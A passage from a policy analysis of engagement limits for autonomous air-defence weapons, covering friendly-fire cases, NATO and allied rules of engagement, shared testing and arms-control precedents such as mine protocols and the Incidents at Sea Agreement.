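The rule would not work without someone willing to enforce it. When the Army tested revised Patriot software after the war, Hawley's team again saw simulated attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, "all-too-frequently". In its request to release the software, the Army mostly ignored the problems with training and human performance.

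### Separate software, tests and orders

More than twenty years later, the services still have trouble sharing one picture of the sky. The Defense Science Board had found that Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft did not routinely exchange and match their data, so a battery could be "very much alone". In their 2017 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs still warned that participants might not see the same identification information, because their systems handled data link messages differently. They advised planners to consider using fewer labels for tracks, which reduces confusion but discards detail. If the navy's software has a label for "probably friendly" and the army's does not, someone has to decide whether the army's screen shows "friendly" or "unknown".

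Belonging to the same service does not prevent friendly fire either. On 22 December 2024 the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Both aviators in the downed jet survived. Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence, but The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It had also not helped plan the 21 December attack on Yemen's Houthi forces.

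The group's data link and identification equipment had been failing for weeks, and the group had done little about it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that the sailors on watch were unsure which identification functions were working. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators mainly blamed the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". Although that may be fair, an envelope that required working identification equipment would have forced someone to check the equipment before the ship could rely on it.

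Services also test their weapons differently. *Machine Failing* describes early Aegis tests in which threats came from a predictable area and crews could tell that an attack was about to start when aircraft left the range. In Patriot's initial operational test, the Army had a single flight simulator and could test only one battery at a time, so interference between neighbouring batteries was unlikely to appear. A joint commander could not infer from good results in both tests how an Aegis ship and two Patriot batteries would behave together. Each service should therefore record which other systems were present during a test, and the services should set a joint envelope cautiously for combinations that nobody has tried.

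Another obstacle is that many orders were written for people. Airspace control orders already use a standard message format that computers can read, but rules of engagement rely on terms such as "hostile intent", which crews have to interpret. Even numbers can be misread. The British summary dates the Tornado's loss to 22 March because it uses Greenwich time, but it was already 23 March in Kuwait. The same confusion could make a weapon whose permission ends at "14:00" stop three hours early or late. At the airfield, suppose the army measures bearings from true north and the air force from magnetic north, and the two differ by five degrees. A block meant to protect the road 800 metres away would be about 70 metres out of place.

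The services could put everything that instruments can measure into one shared file, with fixed units and an expiry time, and leave people to judge hostile intent. Each service would keep its own software but would have to show that the software interprets the file correctly. For instance, testers could give all the guns the same 500 invented situations and compare which situations made each gun fire. Any disagreement would reveal an error in the software or an ambiguity in the file before the guns were loaded.

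Buying the same software for every service would remove many of these disagreements, but it could also make every weapon fail in the same way. The two Patriot batteries, for example, made the same mistake about the F/A-18. A common envelope implemented with different software seems safer, as long as the services can agree on its wording. They have found that difficult before. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Gains in the Doctrine Wars* reports that an earlier edition of the joint air defence doctrine took seven years, with arguments over single words.

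### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

A single organisation might settle such arguments faster. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans to link operators directly with engineers and entrepreneurs, and to move decisions and money closer to frontline units.

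A temporary team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command. In a memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, the team called for guidance to the forces by 4 December, talks with Congress about the command's powers by the end of the month, and a nominee for commander by 7 January. These steps are meant to let the command begin operating by October 2027. The team suggested that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary law.

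The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems quickly and at scale. Neither the announcement nor the memo, as Vincent reports them, mentions common engagement envelopes or a common test standard. The command could still do much to establish common limits, because a buyer for all the services can require every supplier to accept the same envelope file and pass the same tests. Writing these requirements into the first contracts would cost much less than adding them after each service has its own fleet. The command might also make the problem worse if frontline units adapt their drones quickly and nobody tells the nearest air defence battery what has changed.

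Even a successful command would cover only some of the systems in the airspace. The plans reported so far concern drones and robots, while the Patriots, Aegis ships and crewed aircraft belong to the existing services. The area air defence commander would still have to fit all of these systems into one plan.

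## How allied countries agree on an envelope

Allies have no common superior, so they have to negotiate their limits, and each government can still forbid its own forces to take part. They also have reason to care about the limits on one another's weapons, as became clear when the American battery mistakenly shot down the British Tornado.

### What NATO's rules bind

According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), rules of engagement define the circumstances, conditions, degree and manner in which forces under NATO command may use force. The North Atlantic Council, where all 32 member governments sit, authorises these rules when it approves the plan for an operation. A commander at any level can request and justify a change through the chain of command, but only the Council can grant it. Jozwiak (2025) explains in *As NATO Mulls Response To Trespassing Russian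 Warplanes, Can It Shoot Them* that the Council decides unanimously, so one government can block a rule that the other 31 want.

The rules are secret. A Canadian officer testified to members of parliament that publishing them would reveal the forces' tactics to an enemy (openparliament.ca).

Each country still sets its own rules on self-defence and its own limits on its forces. NATO's rules do not limit self-defence, and countries interpret it differently. Some do not let their soldiers use deadly force to protect property, so if a drone were about to hit an empty transport aircraft, one ally's crew might fire while another's held back. Each contingent also remains subject to its own country's law and may bring national caveats, which are limits a country places on what its forces may do in a coalition. According to Tidey (2025), in *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder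 rapid response?*, one country may let its forces shoot on radar readings alone while another requires somebody to see the object first. In fog, the second country's weapons probably could not fire, even though the first's could.

NATO asks contingents to declare their caveats early, which lets commanders plan around them instead of discovering them when a pilot declines to fire. In Politico's *NATO agonizes over leaky air defenses while Russian threat grows* (2025), former NATO spokesperson Oana Lungescu called for greater clarity about the limits.

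Countries have found it much harder to remove caveats than to declare them. NATO leaders discussed reducing them at Riga in 2006, with little result. Rafael Loss of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Tidey that governments want to keep control of decisions about citizens who may kill or die in NATO's name. That is a respectable reason, and it will apply at least as strongly when a machine chooses the target.

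In a standardization agreement, or STANAG, member countries agree to implement a standard in whole or in part, and they may enter reservations. STANAG 2490, for example, records their agreement to use the doctrine on operations. A STANAG could fix the file format, units and compass bearings for an engagement envelope, which would prevent some of the errors that separate services make, but it could not oblige a country to let its launcher fire at five kilometres.

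### The Baltic mission since August 2026

For 22 years, allied fighters in NATO's mission over Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania policed Baltic airspace, mostly by intercepting aircraft and escorting them away. Members dictated how and where the alliance could use their weapons, and some allies complained of a patchwork of rules, according to European Pravda's *ЗМІ* (2026), which cites a Politico report.

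At a summit in Ankara in July 2026, the allies agreed to turn Baltic air policing into an air defence mission. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence mission in* dates the change to 1 August. Pilots no longer need political consultations before they shoot down a drone, according to European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026). NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, an American general, now holds the authority to engage and delegates it to the pilot through an air operations centre at Uedem in Germany. Countries may still attach caveats to their own jets, according to Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, so pilots must still see the target if their government requires it.

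The change saves minutes but removes a check that might catch a mistake. Most of the drones that strayed into allied airspace have been Ukrainian, thrown off course by Russian electronic warfare, so even a correct shot may destroy a friendly drone. The mission first opened fire before the change, in May and June 2026, when a Romanian jet and a French jet each destroyed a stray drone. In September, Italian jets shot down an unidentified drone over Lithuania, according to RUSI's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron*.

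Crewed jets fired all these shots, and Großwald cites the Latvian defence minister as saying that the decision to fire over Latvia came from NATO command. The planned Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative would put sensors and AI-controlled drones along 3,500 kilometres of border. Under the plan, human operators would have the final say on strikes, according to TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*. *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that an initial ability to counter drones is due in 2027.

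### What NATO has agreed on AI

In 2021 NATO allies adopted six principles of responsible use for military AI: lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. Like the 2023 Political Declaration, they are political commitments, not a treaty. Lawfulness means compliance with national and international law "as applicable" (wording reprinted in Paganini, 2021, *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence*), so its requirements can differ between allies. The traceability principle calls for AI that people can understand and review, but this may be checked at NATO level, national level or both, so an ally can satisfy the principle without showing any test results to another ally.

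NATO's autonomy plan of October 2022 lists intended outcomes, including common standards and doctrine, regular exercises and "clear pathways" for introducing autonomous systems in line with the six principles. It does not set a range, a time limit or a human role for any weapon. The Multinational Capability Development Campaign's *Autonomy in Defence Systems* (2014) offered policy guidance that its preface describes as a recommendation.

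A certification standard would come closer to an auditable record. NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on one in February 2023 and planned to finish it that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). It is unclear whether the board issued it. NATO's revised 2024 AI strategy still refers to developing a baseline of good practice in testing and certification.

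NATO describes the standard as a process standard, so even if finished it would cover how developers work but not how often a particular weapon may go wrong. NATO's own bodies would have to comply, but the member countries, which own most of the weapons, could choose whether to use it.

### What the AUKUS trials tested

Australia, Britain and the United States, which cooperate on military technology under the AUKUS pact, have tested AI and robotic vehicles together. In a trial at Upavon in England in April 2023, they ran AI from all three countries on a mixed group of air and ground vehicles, which detected and tracked military targets together. They also exchanged models and retrained some of them while the drones were flying. A trial in South Australia later that year exposed robotic vehicles to electronic and laser attack and to interference with satellite navigation. In 2024 the three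 countries tested shared algorithms that let a human operator find and destroy targets on the ground.

These trials showed that allies can make their software work together. The governments' announcements gave no error rates, and the trials did not produce a common rule on when the software may fire. Retraining the software in flight also complicates the record, as it does for a jammer, and in this case two countries need to know which version detected which target.

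### One airfield with two limits

The airfield's guns reach only 2 km. Suppose Countries A and B each add the same interceptor missile, with a range of 6 km, and a radar that can track small drones from 8 km away. Country A lets its launcher fire automatically at drones up to 5 km away, with at most 20 engagements a day. Country B allows automatic fire only up to 3 km, after an operator has had 10 seconds to veto the shot, and sets no daily cap.

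The common envelope contains only the situations that both countries permit:

*A*common = *A*A ∩ *A*B

The agreed envelope uses the smaller of the two ranges, 3 km rather than Country A's 5 km, and keeps the cap of 20 and the veto. A drone at distance *d* and speed *v* arrives after *t* = *d*/*v*. If the drone flies at 50 metres a second, Country A's rule allows the first missile to launch 5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 seconds before it arrives. The 3 km limit reduces this to 60 seconds.

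The time lost to the veto depends on when the operator's 10 seconds start. If they start when the drone is 3 km away, it flies another 500 metres before anyone may fire, which leaves 50 seconds. If the launcher alerts the operator when the drone is 3.5 km away, the 10 seconds have passed by the time it reaches 3 km, and the full 60 remain. The operator gets the same chance to object in both cases, so Country B loses nothing by agreeing to the earlier start. The common envelope therefore shortens Country A's 100 seconds by 40 or 50 seconds.

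Suppose each attempt takes 17 seconds, including a check on whether the missile hit, and has a 70% chance of success. Country B allows repeated attempts on the same drone after a single chance to veto. The table also includes a faster drone because RUSI puts the cruising speed of Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 at 350 to 500 km/h. The upper figure is about 139 metres a second.

| Rule | Drone at 50 m/s | Drone at 139 m/s |
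|---|---|---|
| Country A's | 100 seconds, 5 attempts, 0.2% get through | 36 seconds, 2 attempts, 9% get through |
| Common, clock starts early | 60 seconds, 3 attempts, 2.7% get through | 22 seconds, 1 attempt, 30% get through |
| Common, clock starts at 3 km | 50 seconds, 2 attempts, 9% get through | 12 seconds, no complete attempt |

The guns might still hit any drone that the missiles missed. The percentages also assume that misses are independent, but a decoy that diverts one missile may well divert the next. Even so, a limit that barely weakens the defence against a slow drone can leave almost no defence against a fast one, so the allies should set the limit for a stated drone speed and revisit it when the enemy's drones change.

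Launch counting and the operator's veto could each undermine the agreement. Each launch is an engagement, so if two launchers keep separate counts, the base could fire 40 missiles under a cap of 20. The launchers need a shared counter, with a limit of ten engagements each if the link between them fails. Unlike a consent requirement, a veto lets the weapon fire when the operator does nothing, even if that is because the screen has frozen. The common envelope should require the weapon to hold fire unless it receives a signal that the screen and veto button are working.

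### Common limits, sectors or a lead nation

If all the allies adopt the strictest limit, no government has to defend a shot that its own orders forbade, and a drone can't cross from one set of limits into another. But each new ally can only shrink the envelope. If Country C joined and required someone to identify the drone by camera, and the camera could do this at 1.5 km, the base would have 30 seconds left, which is enough for one attempt by day but might not be enough for any at night.

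Separate sectors would let each country keep its own rules. Country A could defend the seaward side and Country B the landward side, much as air defence commanders already assign zones to different weapons. An enemy who worked out the arrangement would attack from the landward side, where the defenders open fire later. The boundary would also need care, because a drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 250 metres during a five-second handover, and a missile fired in one sector can land in the other.

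A lead nation could set one rule for the whole base and change it quickly. Country A has a natural claim to that role because the airfield is on its territory, and Associated Press (2025) describes defence as a national prerogative even within NATO. But Country B's soldiers would remain subject to their own law, so Country B would have to issue an order adopting Country A's limits or lend the launcher to Country A's crews. The new Baltic mission is closest to this model, but national caveats still apply there.

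A mixture of common and national rules would probably work best for this airfield. The common limit would apply near the runway, the road and the village, where a wrong shot would do the most harm. Country A would follow its own rules over the closed sea, where the extra attempts are worth having and there are few people to hit. A liaison officer from Country B should be able to stop both launchers whenever its transport aircraft take off.

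### Fighting beside an ally with different treaty duties

Even with separate sectors, Country B's radar crew might pass tracks to Country A's launcher, which then fires without a veto. If a treaty forbade Country B to use such a mode, its government would have to decide whether passing the tracks was lawful. No treaty forbids such a mode today, but allies already face the same problem with cluster munitions.

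The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, forbids its parties to use these weapons or to help anyone else use them. Most NATO members have joined, but the United States has not. Article 21 is meant to let them still fight together. Its third paragraph allows parties to take part in military operations with a non-party that might do things the convention forbids. Under the fourth paragraph, a party still may not develop, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions, or expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munition. The second paragraph requires parties to tell such allies about their obligations and do their best to discourage them from using the weapons.

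Suppose an officer from a party country needs an enemy battery destroyed and calls an American aircraft. The officer may request the strike, but may not request a cluster bomb if the choice of bomb is the officer's alone. If the American pilot chooses the bomb, or the two choose it together, the fourth paragraph does not clearly forbid even an express request for a cluster bomb.

Governments and campaigners disagree about whether a country may give help that stops short of requesting a cluster bomb attack. Human Rights Watch holds that the ban on assistance still applies during joint operations, so refuelling an aircraft for such an attack would be unlawful. Britain and Canada have written wider protection for their own personnel into national law. Reading the treaty to allow more help gives the phrase "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1" some effect, but it could let a country help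 with almost any attack that it may not carry out itself. The Human Rights Watch reading fits the purpose of the treaty better, though a staff officer in a joint headquarters could hardly know which of the day's tasks would contribute to a forbidden strike.

A similar clause for autonomous weapons would let Country B share the airfield with Country A. Country B could not put its own launcher into the forbidden mode, or ask Country A to use that mode when the choice was Country B's alone. The countries could still dispute whether Country B may supply radar tracks to Country A's launcher. The two governments should therefore list in the envelope what Country B's personnel may do for that launcher, so that radar operators do not have to interpret the treaty themselves.

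Several American allies insisted on Article 21 during the negotiations, and some might have stayed outside the convention without it, though critics can fairly say that such clauses weaken a ban by letting a country benefit from weapons it has renounced.

### Relying on an ally's tests

Country B could save a lot of time by accepting Country A's test results. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) lists existing bilateral test and evaluation agreements between the United States and 11 countries, and a multinational programme with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. These allow one country to use another's test sites for a fee, send staff to work there and take part in joint tests. Each government still has to decide whether the results are good enough for its own forces.

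Test results from one country will often apply only partly in another, because results for a trained model hold only for conditions like those of the tests. Stanley-Lockman points out that this is also a reason to test abroad, since a classifier that works on an unfamiliar test range has passed a harder test than one tried only on its home range.

Some of Country A's evidence is more useful to Country B than the rest. Weights 7 missed 18 of 600 drone passes, and that count is as informative for Country B as for Country A if both run the same weights with the same camera in similar surroundings. The operator trial is less useful because Country B's crews have different training and perhaps a display in another language. Country B has to judge for itself whether 18 misses are too many.

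Country B can also check the count without repeating all the tests. Its inspectors could pick 50 of the 600 recordings at random, run them through the classifier again and compare the results with the official ones. If Country A had misreported 60 of the 600, the chance that the sample would contain none of them is about 0.4 per cent. If it had misreported only six, the chance is about 59 per cent. Inspectors would almost certainly find widespread misreporting this way but could easily miss a few cases, so Country B should also examine every recorded failure and some of the narrow passes.

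Airworthiness certification offers armed forces a useful precedent. European military aviation authorities assess one another's procedures and can then accept specified certificates without repeating all the work behind them. This kind of recognition suits a trained model less well than an airframe, because the model changes more often, but the principle of assessing a testing body before accepting its results still applies.

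A country can reuse an ally's test results more easily than its legal review. Article 36 requires each party to apply the international law that binds it, and Country A's lawyers may have had no reason to consider a treaty that only Country B has joined. Country B can use the facts and arguments in Country A's review, but it still has to make its own determination. Its review could also attach a condition that Country A's did not need, such as the 10-second veto.

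### What an ally can see

Country A may be unable to hand over its development record even if it wants to. The record would reveal the range of its sensors, and some of the camera images may have come from a third country, which normally controls who else receives them.

Export controls cover knowledge as well as hardware. American rules, for example, restrict sharing technical data and helping to modify a weapon, so an engineer may need a licence to tell an ally's technicians why a new version misses white drones. Since September 2024, many transfers between approved organisations in the AUKUS countries have been exempt, but technologies on an excluded list still need licences. The manufacturer may also object to sharing this information, since its training methods are valuable to competitors and Country B may be buying from one of them too.

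The allies can get around some of this by letting each other run tests instead of exchanging files. Country B could bring its recordings of gulls and fishing boats to Country A's test centre on a sealed computer, run them through the classifier and take away only the scores. Country A would not have to release the classifier's weights, and Country B would not have to release its recordings.

For daily use, Country B's commander needs a summary of a few pages. It might contain the following.

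| Item | Country B receives | Country A may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Hashes of the weights and firing software, and the threshold | The weights and the manufacturer's training methods |
| Validated envelope | Tested weather, light, backgrounds and target speeds, and other systems present | The sensors' maximum range |
| Results | Trials and failures for each combination of conditions | Most of the recordings |
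| Known faults | What goes wrong, and what the crew must do about it | Technical details that would help an enemy cause the fault |
| Human role | Time allowed for a veto, and errors in operator trials | Names of the operators |
| Legal review | Version, treaties considered, conclusion and conditions | The lawyers' full advice |
| Validity | Expiry date, changes that void the summary, and a contact for incidents | Nothing |

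The countries will argue most about the row on known faults. An entry such as "misses small white drones" would help an enemy, but Country B's crews may die if they don't know about it. Country A could restrict that entry to named officers. It could instead share only an instruction, such as "use both guns against small drones". That would protect the secret better, but Country B could not then judge whether the instruction was enough or notice when it had stopped working.

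A summary is out of date as soon as the software changes. New weights arrive about every 13 weeks. If each country takes six weeks to review them and Country B waits for Country A to finish, the base can use the approved version for one week before the next one arrives. If both countries review at the same time, the base can use each version for seven weeks. The allies could also skip versions that bring no useful improvement.

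If either country changes its launcher's software alone, that launcher should lose the shared permission to fire automatically. Each launcher could send the hash of its installed files to the other country's control centre every morning. If a hash did not match the summary, that launcher would need an operator's consent for every shot until both countries had approved the new version. Either country could then install an urgent correction at once, and its ally would know that day that the launcher had changed.

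## Older agreements that limited weapons acting without an operator

Rivals seldom trust each other enough to check one another's software every day, as allies can. Since 1907, however, they have agreed to several limits on weapons that act without an operator, and to rules for ships and aircraft that meet at close range. These agreements are the best evidence on whether an engagement envelope could hold between countries that suspect each other of cheating. The evidence is mixed, partly because some breaches were much easier for outsiders to see than others.

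### Timers and counts built into weapons

A naval contact mine explodes when any ship hits it, whether a destroyer or a trawler. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 limited how long mines could stay dangerous rather than trying to make them more selective. In the text published by the U.S. State Department, an unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed.

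A limit on time also limits area, as with the Tomahawk's search. A mine drifting at 2 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 43 square kilometres after an hour, and in a circle of nearly 25,000 square kilometres after a day.

The convention's other rules were looser. A country could not mine an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, but a commander could nearly always name another object. A country that stopped watching its anchored mines had to warn shipowners, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit". Countries with older mines had to convert them "as soon as possible", but the convention set no deadline and gave nobody the right to inspect the converted mines.

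The convention also applied only if every country in the war had joined it. The Dutch government's official list of parties, *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, lists a signature but no ratification for Bulgaria, so Bulgaria's entry into the First World War in 1915 would have been enough to release the others. A legal history, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war, though it influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding.

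The wording also became outdated, because "automatic contact mines" leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship's sound or magnetic field. The CAPTOR mine, which listened for submarines and released a torpedo, would therefore fall outside the rules on mines, although the rule on torpedoes that miss would still cover its torpedo. An agreement that limited "neural networks" could become outdated in the same way, so limiting what a weapon may do is safer than naming the mechanism inside it.

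The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has separate protocols that countries join individually. A later one, the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, typically a battery that runs flat, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to ten may still be dangerous after 120 days. Clearance teams cannot tell which ten, so they have to treat every mine they find as live.

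A manufacturer can test these figures. Testing the 1 in 1,000 limit directly would take 2,995 mines without a failure, as many trials as the air force needed for its gulls. But if the two mechanisms fail independently, their failure rates multiply:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

The manufacturer can therefore test separately that the self-destruct device fails less than 10 per cent of the time and that the backup fails less than 1 per cent of the time. To be at least 95 per cent confident in both results together, it needs 36 trials of the self-destruct device and 368 of the backup, or 404 in all, without a failure. The results also carry over to new places better than a classifier's do, because a timer runs much the same in a forest as in a desert, although heat and cold affect batteries.

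Anti-personnel mines laid by hand must meet the same standard unless soldiers guard them inside a marked and fenced perimeter and clear them before leaving. An army can therefore either build a limit into the weapon or control the area around it. One exception closely resembles an engagement envelope because it limits direction, time and place and requires human supervision. A mine that throws its fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees needs neither a timer nor a fence for up to 72 hours if it is right beside the unit that placed it and soldiers watch the area to keep civilians out.

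For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or neutralisation only "to the extent feasible". According to the United Nations record of the meeting at which states adopted the text, China's delegate said that the wording did not prohibit mines without an effective self-destruct mechanism. That reading is hard to refute, whereas a numerical limit such as "10 per cent" leaves much less room for interpretation.

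Checks on compliance are weak. The parties meet every year, submit reports and promise to consult each other about problems, but they have no right to inspect one another's mines. They could also delay meeting the self-destruct standard for older mines by up to nine years. The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* lists 107 parties and an entry-into-force date of 3 December 1998, so for the first parties that delay ended in 2007. Without inspections or published test results, outsiders can't easily tell how many mines met the standard. Many governments decided that better timers were not enough, and in 1997 they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

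The United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) also sets numerical limits. It bans weapons that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, but Article 2 exempts a munition that meets five conditions. It must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, have an electronic self-destruct mechanism, and have an electronic feature that deactivates it if self-destruction fails.

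The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most cluster munitions but permits some that find their own targets. The CBU-105 bomb carries 40 submunitions, too many to be permitted regardless of its other features. Governments generally treat the BONUS and SMArt 155 artillery shells, which carry two submunitions each, as permitted.

An inspector could check the first two conditions by opening the munition, counting the submunitions and weighing them. The other conditions are less demanding than they look. The convention sets no maximum failure rate for the self-destruct mechanism, and a submunition designed to engage a single object meets the condition even if it sometimes hits the wrong one, such as a bus. The limit on the number of submunitions is still useful because it caps each munition at nine engagements, and a software update cannot raise that number.

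Parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions report on their stocks every year and can ask one another for clarification, but they cannot demand inspections. Even so, by the end of 2023 they had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. The convention has done less to restrain countries outside it. Russia and Ukraine, which never joined, have both used cluster munitions since 2022. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025.

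### Duties to keep records

Amended Protocol II allows armies to use some weapons only if they keep records. An army may not scatter mines from a distance unless it records the estimated area they cover, their number and types, the time of laying and the self-destruct period. For other minefields, the record must give the location relative to at least two reference points and describe the mines' fuses, lifetimes and any devices that set them off when someone tries to remove them. Where feasible, it should also show where every mine is.

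The protocol also requires newer mines to be marked with their country of origin, month and year of production, and serial or lot number. If a clearance team finds twenty mines with failed timers from one lot, it can warn other teams to expect more failures in that lot. An autonomous weapon's version number could serve the same purpose if investigators can recover it from the wreckage.

The secrecy rules for minefield records are a useful model for operating logs. Armies may keep these records to themselves during the fighting. Once active hostilities end, they must give the other side and the UN Secretary-General the records for areas they no longer control. If either side's forces are still in the other's territory, both may withhold whatever their security requires until those forces leave. Peacekeepers who ask for the location of minefields can get it sooner but must keep it confidential.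 A similar rule for autonomous weapons could let each side seal its logs during a war, deposit hashes of them with a neutral body, and open the logs afterwards.

Protocol V of the CCW, which entered into force in 2006, extends the duty to explosive weapons more generally, because shells and bombs that fail to explode can kill people years later. Parties must record what they fired and where "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable", and share this information after the fighting, subject to their security interests. The protocol's annex suggests recording the areas targeted and the approximate number and type of munitions, but this is voluntary. For attacks that took place before it applied, the Convention on Cluster Munitions only "strongly encourages" past users to help with clearance, including by supplying strike locations where these are available.

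There is little public evidence of whether armies kept these records. One reason is that the suggested topics for annual reports under Amended Protocol II include training, mine clearance, technical requirements and legislation, but not minefield records. A government could therefore report diligently every year without mentioning whether its units had recorded any minefields.

In the best-known case of delayed sharing, Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in 2006 but did not give UN peacekeepers its strike data until May 2009. Clearance teams worked for nearly three years without data that already existed. This is a single case, and Protocol V did not bind Israel, so it is weak evidence of how the protocol's parties behave. Like the Minab inquiry, however, it suggests that a duty to record needs a deadline for disclosure.

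### Rules for ships and aircraft that meet

In May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes over the American aircraft carrier Essex and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. This was one of many dangerous encounters in those years. The United States proposed talks that spring, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972.

The agreement governed how ships and aircraft behaved near each other, but did not limit how many ships either side had or what weapons they carried. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) summarises its rules. Ships must stay well clear of each other and use agreed signals. They may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up another ship's bridge. Pilots must take care near ships that are launching aircraft and may not perform aerobatics above ships. The rules apply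 only outside territorial waters. According to *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016), surveillance ships may keep watching but must avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ships they watch.

The crews collect the evidence of violations themselves. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) requires a prompt message, which officers can discuss with the Russian naval attaché, and then a written report within 15 working days. The report should include a chronology, a reconstruction on a chart and, if possible, narrated video with part of the crew's own ship in the foreground for perspective. If Russia makes the allegation, the American units involved must also report. Fleet commanders keep the evidence until they have the results of a review where both navies go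 through the cases, so each side in effect keeps an auditable record for the other to examine.

The results were good, though the statistics are weak. Pedrozo cites a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years, but the figure is second-hand, and relations were improving anyway, since the two governments signed the agreement at a friendly summit. The 1973 Yom Kippur War is more persuasive evidence. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. Other governments evidently saw some value in the idea. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists 12 NATO members, including the United States, with agreements of this kind.

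Violations still occurred. In February 1988, Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea, though in waters that the Soviet Union claimed as territorial, where the agreement did not apply. In April 2016, two Russian Su-24 aircraft flew low and close past the destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) described such episodes as "rare hiccups" in 44 years.

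In June 1989 the two countries extended the approach to encounters on land and in territorial waters. The United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990) covers accidental entry into the other country's territory, harmful use of lasers, harmful interference with command and control networks, and dangerous obstruction inside a "Special Caution Area". Both sides must agree to designate such an area, and either can later withdraw from the arrangement. A joint commission was to meet at least once a year to discuss compliance.

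The 1989 agreement's rule on interference allows a unit that detects harmful interference in peacetime to tell the forces it suspects. If those forces establish that they are the cause, they must act quickly to stop it. An ordinary jamming crew can check what it is transmitting, but the crew of a jammer that composes its own signals may need a detailed operating log to find out. Without one, the complaint could go unresolved while the interference continued. It is hard to judge how well the agreement has worked, because the two sides have published little about their use of it.

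The 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea has more participants but is not legally binding. It gives Pacific navies common signals and advises commanders not to aim guns, missiles or fire-control radar at other ships. Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts* quotes an official who accepted that "if you're intent on causing trouble, you're going to cause trouble".

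Encounters between China and the United States support this. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, their 1998 maritime safety agreement borrowed much from the 1972 model but left out its signalling system. The two countries added rules of behaviour in 2014. Chinese warships have still risked collisions with American ships several times, according to Tom Shugart's CNAS report *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024).

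Pedrozo opposed a U.S.-Chinese version of the 1972 agreement, partly because navies were not causing most of the trouble. In 2009, two Chinese cargo ships directed by government vessels tried to snag the underwater cable of the American surveillance ship Impeccable and then stopped in front of it. Rules between navies would not have bound the cargo ships. Shugart doubts that outsiders can readily tell whether an uncrewed boat belongs to a state or to a company working for one, so these boats could create the same problem on a larger scale.

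The older agreements also cover drones unevenly. The 1972 text defines aircraft as "manned", while the 1989 text covers any military aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft interfered with an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and collided with it, and the drone crashed. Read literally, the 1972 rules on approaching aircraft did not protect the drone. The 1989 agreement covers drones, but none of its four categories clearly includes flying into one outside a Special Caution Area. Better wording might not have helped. Shugart thinks no such agreement would have stopped a country that wanted to interfere. Violent incidents in the Black Sea have since surged, according to CBS News' *How the Black Sea front in the Russia-Ukraine war* (2026). Peacetime rules are of little use against attacks that someone has ordered.

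### The proposed autonomous incidents agreement

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who both worked on Directive 3000.09, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). The agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near another country's forces, especially at sea and in the air. Governments could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas and use a hotline when something went wrong.

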